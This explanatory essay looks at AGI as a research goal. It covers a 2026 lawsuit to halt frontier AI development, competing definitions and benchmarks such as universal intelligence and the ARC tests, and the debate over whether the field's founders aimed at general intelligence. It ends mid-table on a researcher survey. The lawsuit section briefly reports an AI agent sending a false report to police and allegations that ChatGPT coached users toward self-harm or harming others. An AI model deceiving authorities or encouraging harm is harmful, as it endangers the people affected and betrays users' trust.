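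When the 2023 letter called for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that talk of hypothetical powerful minds distracted from harm companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Gebru doesn't want anyone to build AGI either, so she disagrees with the letter more about the reasons for stopping than about whether to stop.

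Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophes distract people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Their experiments, published in 2025, involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophes made participants more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured only opinions, though. Lawmakers' time and research budgets are limited, so concern about catastrophes could still draw them away from immediate harms.

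### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

Lawsuits have begun to combine the two kinds of concern. On November 12, 2026, four non-profits, including Heat Initiative and the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack, then covers other incidents, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders on the risk to civilisation. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes related cases in which eight states allege that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. The states want a court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving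 models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

The non-profits rely on a California law against unfair business practices, and no court has yet ruled on their claims. They list developing AGI or superintelligence among the practices they consider unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They want an order that would bar the companies from developing or deploying "more capable systems" and bar AI from directing research into them, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). A judge could enforce that order without defining AGI, but would still need a way to tell whether one system is more capable than another. The judge would need a definition to hold that developing AGI is itself unlawful, and the companies' executives disagree about whether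 they have already built AGI.

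## Whether the goal is defined well enough to guide research

People have defined AGI many times, though many others use the term without knowing any of the definitions. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that only about 70% of people at the biggest AI conference and 10% of the public seemed to know what the letters stand for. Critics of AGI as a research goal object that researchers can't aim at it because nobody can define it. A legal ban would raise a related problem, since a judge who forbade companies to develop AGI would have to tell them what it is.

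Goldfeder and colleagues sort the definitions partly by scope, which can be everything computable, everything people can do, or only what people consider important. The choice makes a large difference to a researcher deciding what to try next and how to tell whether it worked.

### Universal intelligence

The most precise definition is also the hardest to use. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter started by describing intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds, such as a maze, a game or a stock market. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward, a number showing how well it is doing. In one example, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads and wins a dollar when it is right. It should always guess one if the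 coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent should notice and change its guess.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter gave each one a weight and added up the results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π, and Σ sums over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so one that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

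They favoured simple environments because they consider it part of intelligence to prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will predict 10, although the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 fits those numbers equally well and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Goldblum and colleagues found that real data tend to be simple, which gives the appeal some support but doesn't show that each extra bit should exactly halve an environment's importance.

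Deep Blue has very little intelligence by this measure, because it can only play chess, and describing chess takes a fairly long program. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can learn a little in many environments.

Suppose only three environments exist, A, B and C, and their shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. A specialist earns the full reward in A and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist earns 0.55 everywhere.

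| Agent | A (weight 1/2) | B (weight 1/4) | C (weight 1/8) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | about 0.48 |

The specialist scores slightly higher. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs it. Suppose that on another machine the program for C takes 1 bit and the program for A takes 3. The weights of A and C swap, so the specialist's total drops to 0.125 while the generalist's stays at about 0.48. By this measure, the generalist is now almost four times as intelligent as the specialist, though neither agent has changed.

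Legg and Hutter argued that the choice of machine matters little. Anyone can run one machine's programs on another by adding a translator, so the shortest program grows by at most the translator's length. This is a good argument about K, but the formula uses 2^(−K), so a few added bits change the weight a lot. Two bits divided A's weight by four. A 20-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of about a million, and real translators are usually much longer. In 2015, Hutter and Jan Leike concluded that the measure was "entirely subjective".

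Also, no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) worked around this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* by generating random programs in a very small language, using them as environments and averaging the rewards that each of several simple agents earned. Their test can rank small learning programs, but researchers have not adopted it for language models. The definition has been more useful for proving theorems about ideal agents. It also gives researchers a reason to try one method in many environments, as DeepMind did with 49 Atari games.

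### Learning efficiency and the ARC tests

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can produce skill at any fixed task with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much it practised, and how different the new tasks are from anything it has met. If two students start with the same knowledge and get the same mark, but one studied for a week and the other for a year, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

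Chollet also published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, such as filling every enclosed shape with yellow, and then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as how to count and recognise objects.

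For five years, models that only predicted text did badly on these puzzles, however large they became. Scores rose when developers got models to reason at length before answering, so the test had identified a real weakness. It also changed what people worked on. ARC Prize (2024), the organisation that runs the tests, knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had shifted their priorities to ARC, and 1,430 teams entered that year's contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 8,466 teams in 2026. There is no evidence this clear that any other definition of AGI has guided research.

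However, the tests have quickly become too easy. ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles, came out in 2025. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, followed in March 2026. That May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* scored GPT-5.5 at 0.43%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, with the company's own memory features | ARC-AGI-3, with standard software |
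|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

With the standard software, all a model keeps between moves is the notes it chooses to write down. The companies' features also preserve its hidden reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that those two changes tripled GPT-5.6's score. ARC Prize keeps the standard software to compare all models on equal terms, and it thinks a future AGI should succeed under those conditions. But people playing the games don't lose their train of thought after each move, so the higher scores seem the fairer comparison with them.

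ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Whether a model is efficient depends on what you count. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But its near-perfect run cost almost $19,000, more than ARC Prize would have had to pay people to attempt a thousand games.

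Chollet's definition also counts earlier experience, which for a language model includes much of the internet and any practice puzzles its developers wrote. Outsiders can't measure this experience. Commercial services have handled the 120 puzzles behind the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges as a risk. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed that a Gemini model, given a puzzle only as numbers, used the test's own colour code in its reasoning, so it had probably seen many ARC puzzles in training.

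Another difficulty is that specialised systems can also score well on ARC tests. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest with a program that scored 91.25% and runs without an internet connection. A model with only 76 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of GPT-3's size, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard after training from scratch, but that does not mean it is a third of the way to AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that ARC's benefits outweigh the publicity-driven chase for scores that it encourages.

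ARC Prize agrees that a perfect score on its test would not prove AGI, and it replaces each test once models master it. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which will test the ability to invent new ideas, in early 2027. This makes AGI a goal that keeps changing, but each version gives researchers something definite to work on.

### Jobs, levels and cognitive tests

Other definitions specify what a machine should be able to do. OpenAI's charter defines general intelligence as outperforming people at "most" economically valuable work, which could mean most jobs or most of the value. Suppose an economy has 60 cleaners who earn $30,000 a year and 40 engineers who earn $100,000. A machine that can do all of the engineering and none of the cleaning can do 40% of the jobs but 69% of the work by value.

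In 2025 OpenAI introduced a partial measure called GDPval, in which professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with an experienced person's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 did at least as well as the person in 70.9% of comparisons. But the tasks are separate assignments on a computer, so a high score wouldn't show that a model could hold down a job, as Nilsson's employment test requires. EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for Astra, the model with which Brockman welcomed the AGI era. The charter can help a company decide which tasks to work on but gives a researcher few clues about what today's models lack.

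Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate AI systems separately on generality and performance. On their performance scale, an "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" one matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" beats 90% of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" beats 99%, and a "superhuman" system beats everyone. In 2023 they classed AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging. These terms are useful for people who would otherwise misunderstand each other because one is thinking of generality and the other of performance.

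"Levels of AGI" leaves the choice of tasks to later work, and its general levels require a certain performance on only "most" tasks. A model that beats 99% of skilled adults on six tasks out of ten and loses to nearly all of them on the other four would count as a virtuoso AGI, even though it would do poorly in a job that requires all ten. The models of 2026 are uneven in this way.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, came closest to a complete test. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". For a century, psychologists have given people many different tests and grouped abilities whose scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten abilities from the leading theory of this kind, tested models on each and scored each out of 10, so that a total of 100 means AGI.

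| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This table is more useful to a researcher than the charter. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, so a laboratory that wants AGI should work on that. Developers had partly hidden the problem by letting models reread long conversations, which works only until they get too long.

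The total score is less informative because it depends on the weights. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities split the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%. A future model could also score 90% and still forget everything a colleague taught it the day before. Tests that work for people may also not work for machines. A person with a large vocabulary can usually follow a new argument, but a model with the same vocabulary may not be able to.

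### Has AGI already arrived?

In early February 2026, months before GPT-6, four scholars argued in *Nature* that language models already had general intelligence. They were two philosophers (Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks), a machine learning researcher (Mikhail Belkin) and a linguist (Leon Bergen). They thought people should not demand more of a machine than of each other, since no individual is good at everything, and people make mistakes and remember things that never happened.

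According to Johnson, who described the essay for the University of California, it sorts the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is literacy and ordinary conversation. The middle tier includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. The essay concluded that the best models had reached the lower two tiers. Nine months later, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which must come close to the highest.

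Philosophers criticised the essay in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story pointed out that the four scholars define general intelligence by human abilities, as the capacity to do almost all cognitive tasks that people can do, yet dismiss tasks that involve movement as a human-centred bias. Will Conner thought they were too quick to set aside the view that general intelligence requires forming one's own goals. They had compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

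Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. In principle, a huge look-up table could hold a good reply to every possible message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table could never exist, since there are about 10^143 possible messages of just 100 letters and spaces, and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant, because the example shows that intelligence can't simply be producing the right answers. This is a good objection to defining intelligence by behaviour, but a much weaker one to setting a research goal that way, because a patient who needs a correct diagnosis has little reason to care whether the machine is truly intelligent.

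Critics say that language models learn inefficiently because they need vastly more examples than a child. In their *Nature* essay, Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good as one who took a year. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because the two sides define intelligence differently.

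In response to similar claims about the models of early 2026, Todd compared the models with the most prominent definitions of AGI. He concluded that they were impressively general but not yet AGI, because they were still worse than almost everyone at some cognitive tasks.

Sceptics change definitions too. When Jensen Huang announced in September that AGI had arrived, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but Forrester observes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that Marcus then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

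Andrew Ng wants to settle such arguments with a practical test. In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), he proposed the Turing-AGI Test, in which a judge designs several days of work that can be done with a computer, an internet connection and ordinary software. The work might be training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Neither the machine nor the person knows the task in advance, so developers can't tune a model to it as they do with published benchmarks.

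The test includes a training period, so it covers learning as well as performance. But a judge would need to repeat it many times. A machine that can match skilled people in only 90% of jobs has a 35% chance of passing ten randomly chosen tests in a row (0.9^10). Cutting that chance to 4% would take about 30 tests, each of which would occupy a judge and a skilled professional for days.

Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work is similar in spirit to ARC, but the results were very different. Hong published the disappointing results of Epoch's test on November 17, the date listed in ARC Prize's table for GPT-6.2's perfect score. Someone who defines AGI by either test will therefore badly misjudge how AI performs on the other.

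### When a vague goal does harm

Supporters of AGI can reply that other fields have done well with vague goals. Cancer is hundreds of diseases, and "cure" can mean anything from five years without symptoms to never having to think about it again. Oncologists have still made progress, and they can recognise it without defining a cure. In the main trial of imatinib, a drug for one type of leukaemia, 89% of the patients who started on it were alive five years later.

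Biologists worked out the structure of DNA and the genetic code without an agreed definition of life, and they still disagree about whether viruses are alive. They could study clear examples, such as bacteria and peas, and leave the borderline cases for later. AI researchers also have a clear example of general intelligence, since most of them think humans have it.

The lack of a definition of life became a problem when biologists had to decide whether they had found it on Mars. In 1976 the two Viking landers added nutrients containing radioactive carbon to Martian soil, and the soil gave off radioactive gas, as it would if microbes were eating the nutrients. This met the criterion the experimenters had set beforehand for a positive result. But another instrument found no sign of the organic molecules that microbes are made of, and most scientists decided that unusual soil chemistry had produced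 the gas. The test gave a measurable result, but it turned out not to measure what the experimenters cared about. ARC Prize is in much the same position when a model scores 100% on its test and it declines to call the model AGI.

Vagueness is therefore most harmful when something depends on declaring that the goal has been reached. OpenAI and Microsoft ran into this problem when they made parts of their partnership depend on AGI. In October 2025 they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI, but they published no definition for the experts to apply. Ng also sees harm to people with no stake in such contracts. He says some school students avoid certain subjects because they expect AGI to make them pointless, and some executives plan investments around abilities that he doubts AI will have within a year or two.

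A vague, distant goal also does harm when researchers use it to judge the next experiment. Oncologists testing a drug decide in advance what to measure, such as survival after five years, instead of asking whether the drug brings the cure for cancer closer. This means the drug can fail the test. AI researchers can do the same, for example by predicting that their model will remember next week what a user teaches it today, at least 80% of the time, without rereading the conversation. This prediction could be false, and it addresses the weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5. A researcher who wants AGI and one who only wants a better office assistant could agree on that experiment without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

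## Whether disavowing the goal breaks with the field's founding aims

Some researchers say that general intelligence is not, or should not be, the aim of AI. Critics object that the field's founders set out to pursue it. Stuart Russell also accuses some AI researchers of inconsistency, because they work towards general intelligence and then reassure the public that nobody will ever build it. The founders' papers only partly support the historical objection. The founders shared a very broad ambition, but most of them planned much narrower work for the next year.

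### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". This is a general aim, though it leaves out physical work. Turing accepted that his machine might have no legs, so it could not go out to fill the coal scuttle.

Turing proposed to program something like a child's mind and then educate it. He guessed that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. Playing his imitation game well might take a billion binary digits of storage. Sixty people who each wrote a thousand digits a day would need about fifty years to fill that by hand, even if they discarded nothing, so teaching the machine seemed quicker. It would learn from rewards and punishments, and from instructions in a symbolic language.

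Turing was not sure where work on machine intelligence should start. Many people favoured chess, but researchers could also equip a machine with the best available sense organs and teach it English as they would a child. He thought they should try both, so a chess programmer was following his advice as faithfully as someone teaching a machine English. His friend Robin Gandy recalled that Turing meant "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" more as propaganda than as philosophy, so it is not a detailed research plan.

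### What the Dartmouth organisers proposed

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories asked the Rockefeller Foundation to help ten people spend two months studying "artificial intelligence". McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They listed seven topics:

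1. **Automatic computers:** how to write programs that make full use of existing machines.
2. **Language:** how to program a computer to use one.
3. **Neuron nets:** how to arrange imaginary nerve cells so that they form concepts.
4. **The size of a calculation:** how to measure the work a problem requires.
5. **Self-improvement:** how a machine could make itself better.
6. **Abstractions:** how a machine could form them from what it senses.
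7. **Randomness and creativity:** whether creative thinking is competent thinking plus some well-guided chance.

None of the topics listed in the Dartmouth proposal is an application, which supports the view that the field began as a search for general intelligence. But the topics are separate problems, and the organisers hoped only for a significant advance on one or more of them that summer. The fourth topic, the size of a calculation, grew into computational complexity theory, which most of its specialists study without aiming to build a mind.

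The conjecture also has two readings. It could mean that for each feature of intelligence, some machine could be built to simulate it, or that one machine could be built to simulate them all. A chess program and a translation program support the first reading but are not progress toward the single machine in the second. In a later note to people interested in the subject, McCarthy and colleagues defined the problem as making a machine "behave in ways that would be called intelligent" in a person, a definition that a good chess program also meets.

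On either reading, the conjecture is about what is possible, not about what researchers should build. A researcher can accept it and still prefer to work on software that reads mammograms, but one who calls general intelligence impossible contradicts it.

The organisers each attached a plan for their own research. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon joined later and added four pages in March 1956, which Brooks (2018) summarises in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*.

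| Founder | What they planned to work on |
|---|---|
| Shannon | Reliable computing with unreliable parts; simple environments, each with a model brain that adapts to it |
| Minsky | A learning machine that builds an internal model of its surroundings and tries out solutions there first |
| Rochester | A program that shows originality on some limited class of problems |
| McCarthy | An artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to itself |
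| Newell and Simon | Programs that play chess and prove theorems; theories of how machines might learn and solve problems |

Shannon's work on reliability would have been useful to any telephone company. The other plans were narrow too, but the researchers mostly presented them as steps towards something larger. Shannon thought any machine or animal could cope with only a limited class of environments, much as Yann LeCun argues about people today. He planned to start with easy environments and work up towards theorems, music and chess. Rochester did not know "how many years or generations" it would take to write a program with real originality.

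The founders also disagreed about how openly to state their ambition. McCarthy and Shannon had been collecting papers for a book, and Shannon, who did not want to seem arrogant, ruled out any title that suggested machine intelligence. They called it *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so he named the summer project "artificial intelligence" to "nail the flag to the mast", as he recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (McCarthy, 1987).

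Newell and Simon kept calling their work "complex information processing" for some years. McCarthy later remarked that the organisations that resisted his term "artificial intelligence" longest contributed little. That seems harsh on Newell and Simon, since he also recalled that only their team and Arthur Samuel, who was teaching a computer to play checkers, brought results from working programs to Dartmouth.

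Their aims were ambitious despite their dull name. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, quotes their 1957 prediction that machines would, in a "visible future", handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". No other founder publicly committed to generality so clearly in those years.

### Cybernetics and pattern recognition

Some other researchers studying intelligent machines in 1955 had different aims. In 1948, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had given the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a target and acts on the difference, and Wiener thought nerves and muscles did something similar when a person picked up a pencil. Cyberneticists wanted one theory to cover brains, machines and even societies. Their goal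 was as ambitious as AI's, but they cared more about the theory than about building a machine with every human ability. McCarthy kept his distance, partly to avoid accepting Wiener "as guru or having to argue with him", according to *Dartmouth workshop*.

Researchers in pattern recognition wanted computers to sort shapes, letters and sounds, and banks and post offices wanted machines that could read. Some researchers had grander hopes. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network, which learned in about fifty trials to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron eventually to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

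An AI researcher who only wants to build a system that reads X-rays has respectable predecessors in the 1950s, but most of them were not among the people who named the field.

### The complaint that the field lost its way

Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, argued that AI's main goal was at first to give programs the general problem-solving abilities of people, and that the field then shifted to "performance programs" that were very competent in one area. He thought the field was already turning back towards generality, but that turn came about 25 years later.

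A decade or so later, Nilsson's *Routes to the Summit* compared human-level AI to an unclimbed mountain with rival base camps, such as Rosenblatt's for neural nets and McCarthy's for logic. In his account, when the climb got hard, some climbers said it was nobler to use their gear to help people along the route. Others found their gear was so good that they left for "green valleys" to work on problems in biology, business and defence. Nilsson thought the remaining climbers might need another fifty years or longer to reach the summit.

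In *Dartmouth and Beyond*, McCarthy complained that too much of the field's effort was going into applications and too little into basic problems. One basic problem was non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. If someone hires you to build a birdcage, you assume the bird can fly, but you drop the assumption when you learn that it is a penguin. McCarthy wanted a general way for machines to do this. He proposed supporting young researchers for five years each, normally without progress reports, and suggested using AAAI's remaining $7 million.

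Language models now easily handle exceptions like the penguin, a bird that can't fly, although nobody has given them the general logic McCarthy was looking for. He was right that distant goals need long-term funding, but probably wrong about which research to fund.

Minsky's criticism was harsher. In 1991 he faulted symbolic AI researchers for choosing well-defined problems, which led to useful programs that failed outside their own domains. In a 2003 lecture he called AI "brain-dead since the 1970s". He complained that the builders of expert systems started from scratch for every new problem, and that graduate students were wasting years soldering "stupid little robots".

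The robots Minsky criticized are an awkward example of the field losing its way. Rodney Brooks, whose laboratory at MIT was famous for building them, wanted general intelligence as much as Minsky did, but thought it needed a body. Some of the work Minsky condemned was therefore a different approach to the same goal.

Brooks denies that the field ever lost sight of the goal. He thinks human-level intelligence was what drew most researchers into AI for its first sixty years. Many of them spent years on the "blocks world", in which programs reasoned about toy blocks, because their tools let them make progress there on problems that mattered for intelligence, not because they wanted to stack blocks. Elsewhere in the essay, Brooks claims that "all researchers in AI" ultimately wanted general intelligence. "Most" is more plausible, but he cites no survey for either claim.

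Nilsson and Brooks can both be right, because Brooks describes what drew people to the field and Nilsson describes what they ended up doing. A student may take up AI to build a mind but spend a career on a practical problem such as airline scheduling.

### The charge of inconsistency

The complaint about lost direction becomes an accusation if it goes like this:

1. The founders of AI aimed at general intelligence.
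2. People who work under the field's name take on its founding aim.
3. Many AI researchers disavow that aim.
4. So they are breaking a commitment that came with the name.

In 2019 Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, made a different argument, which concerns what researchers do and say now. It amounts to this:

1. AI researchers are trying to build machines at least as intelligent as people.
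2. Nobody can sensibly try to build something while believing it to be impossible.
3. When others ask what will happen if they succeed, some AI researchers reply that success is impossible.
4. So those researchers should either stop trying or stop giving that reply.

Russell mainly criticized the 2016 AI100 panel, which thought a "race of superhuman robots" was probably impossible. He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He found it odd to "defend AI by saying that AI will never succeed in its goals", and pointed out that the panel had offered no evidence. He suspected tribalism, an urge to defend the field together when outsiders seem to attack it.

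Russell was a little uncharitable, because a person can doubt that a race of film-style robots will ever exist and still expect a very intelligent computer program. Peter Stone, who chaired the panel, has long helped lead RoboCup, a competition whose official goal is for robot footballers to beat the human world champions by 2050. Such a team would be superhuman at football but might be unable to do anything else. Still, the panel was writing for people worried about AI in general, and many would have taken the panel's sentence as reassurance about AI as a whole.

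The argument also works against researchers who say only that success is very unlikely. Suppose success has probability p and would bring a benefit B. Research that costs C is worthwhile only if p × B exceeds C, so p must be above C/B. If success could also do harm D, and precautions costing S would prevent it, then ignoring the danger is sensible only if p × D is less than S, so p must be below S/D. For example, if a laboratory spends $100 million on a goal worth $1 trillion, and $1 million of precautions would prevent a $1 trillion loss, p would have to be both above one in 10,000 and below one in a million, which is impossible. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether such cheap precautions would work. But the same conflict arises whenever the possible harm is at least as large as the benefit and the precautions cost less than the research.

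### Do founders bind their successors?

The simplest reply is that researchers have no obligation to pursue McCarthy's aims. The Rockefeller Foundation gave him $7,500, about half of what he had asked for, and later researchers did not commit themselves to his conjecture by taking jobs in computer science.

Chemistry is a good precedent for a field giving up an early aim. For centuries alchemists tried to turn lead into gold, while also making medicines, dyes and alloys, and until about 1700 writers used "alchemy" and "chemistry" more or less interchangeably. Robert Boyle, one of the founders of modern chemistry, spent years trying to make gold and in 1689 helped to persuade Parliament to repeal a law against it. Eighteenth-century chemists gradually dropped the aim but kept skills such as distilling and careful weighing. Chemists who do practical work today, such as developing paint, are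 not betraying Boyle by no longer trying to make gold.

However, chemists eventually had a scientific reason to give up. Gold is an element, and no chemical reaction turns one element into another. AI researchers have never found a comparable reason why a machine could not match a brain.

Dropping an aim also doesn't make it unachievable. When Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy discovered in 1901 that thorium was changing into another element, Rutherford reportedly begged Soddy not to call it transmutation, in case people took them for alchemists. AI researchers of the 1990s would have understood his concern. In replies to his readers, Brooks cited thousands of years of failure to turn lead into gold as a warning about how long AI might take. But between 2015 and 2018, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used a theory of the atomic nucleus that no alchemist had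 to turn lead into about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold.

The founders' aim does not bind anyone, so the accusation of a broken commitment fails. This defense does not help researchers who still hold the aim but deny that they can achieve it.

### Did the founders share an aim at all?

Someone could also reply that there was no single founding aim to break with. McCarthy's recollection of the workshop gives this some support. He said that there was "no real joint work", and that nearly everyone came for short periods and mainly continued their existing work. The founders did not agree on what would count as success either. In 1956 Shannon and McCarthy objected to Turing's test with the same look-up-table argument that Tim Maudlin made 70 years later.

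The founders disagreed mainly about where to start, what to call the work and how to tell when they had finished. None of them proposed stopping at machines that did one job well. Their disagreements are a good reason not to cite them in support of one method, such as logic, but only weak evidence against the claim that most of the founders hoped for general intelligence in the end.

### Is practical work a way of pursuing the goal?

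A researcher who works on translation may reply that such work is the best route to general intelligence. The history of the transformer supports this, since its inventors were trying to improve translation. Nilsson's list of tools for reaching general intelligence included reinforcement learning, which people used for many practical problems and which OpenAI later used to train models to reason. But not all practical work leads to general intelligence, and a better program for reading mammograms may contribute nothing to it.

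Researchers who give this reply have not disavowed the goal, so they can't also reassure people that it is unreachable. But those who value practical work for its own sake can believe that general intelligence is impossible and still have good reason to do their work, because a translation program is useful either way.

### "Not soon" and "not our aim"

A researcher can be devoted to the goal and refuse to promise it soon, as McCarthy did. In a 1977 interview that Russell quotes, McCarthy said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that reaching the goal would take five to 500 years. His slides from George W. Bush's presidency still give the same range.

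This is consistent, but a range that begins at five years is not very reassuring. Russell argues that even a distant danger may require work now, because the right time to start also depends on how long the preparations take. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to think about deflecting it.

Brooks was consistent too, but his forecast looks worse now than when he made it. In 2018 he warned journalists not to come back in ten years and ask where AGI was, because it "isn't coming any time soon", and he denied that the field was at an inflection point. OpenAI released its first GPT model that June. His ten years run until 2028, but people already disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

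### Which disavowals the charges catch

| What the researcher says | Does it depart from the founders? | Does Russell's charge apply? |
|---|---|---|
| "My own work is about something else" | No; people at Dartmouth also kept to their own projects | No |
| "General intelligence is a long way off" | No; McCarthy thought it might take 500 years | Only if the researcher uses it as a reason not to prepare |
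| "The field should have other goals" | Yes, openly | No |
| "Nobody should build it, because it is dangerous" | It rejects the aim but accepts that success is possible | No |
| "Nobody can build it", from someone who isn't trying to | Yes; it contradicts the Dartmouth conjecture | No, but the claim needs evidence |
| "Nobody can build it", from someone who is trying to | Yes | Yes |

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are in the third row. They deliberately depart from the founders' aims and give their reasons, so pointing out the departure is not an argument against their position.

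Probably few individuals belong in the last row. More often, one researcher pursues general intelligence while another, who works on something else, reassures the public. Neither is inconsistent, although a listener who treats "AI researchers" as one group will hear a contradiction. The charge of inconsistency is stronger against a panel that writes for the whole field, because it represents both researchers.

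The charge mostly doesn't apply to the leading companies of 2026, which say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence. Several of their leaders admit that it could be catastrophic. Russell now makes a more serious accusation. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he thinks the companies are recklessly gambling with the future of the human species.

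## What researchers say they want, and how the goal shapes what gets studied

Panels and company leaders have often spoken for AI researchers as a group. In surveys of researchers themselves, most have not put AGI first, but most have not wanted to halt work on it either. Researchers' preferences have only limited influence on what gets built, because a few companies control most of the money and computing power.

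### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 AAAI published a survey of its community along with its report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America, according to The Decoder. Their answers about AGI included these:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
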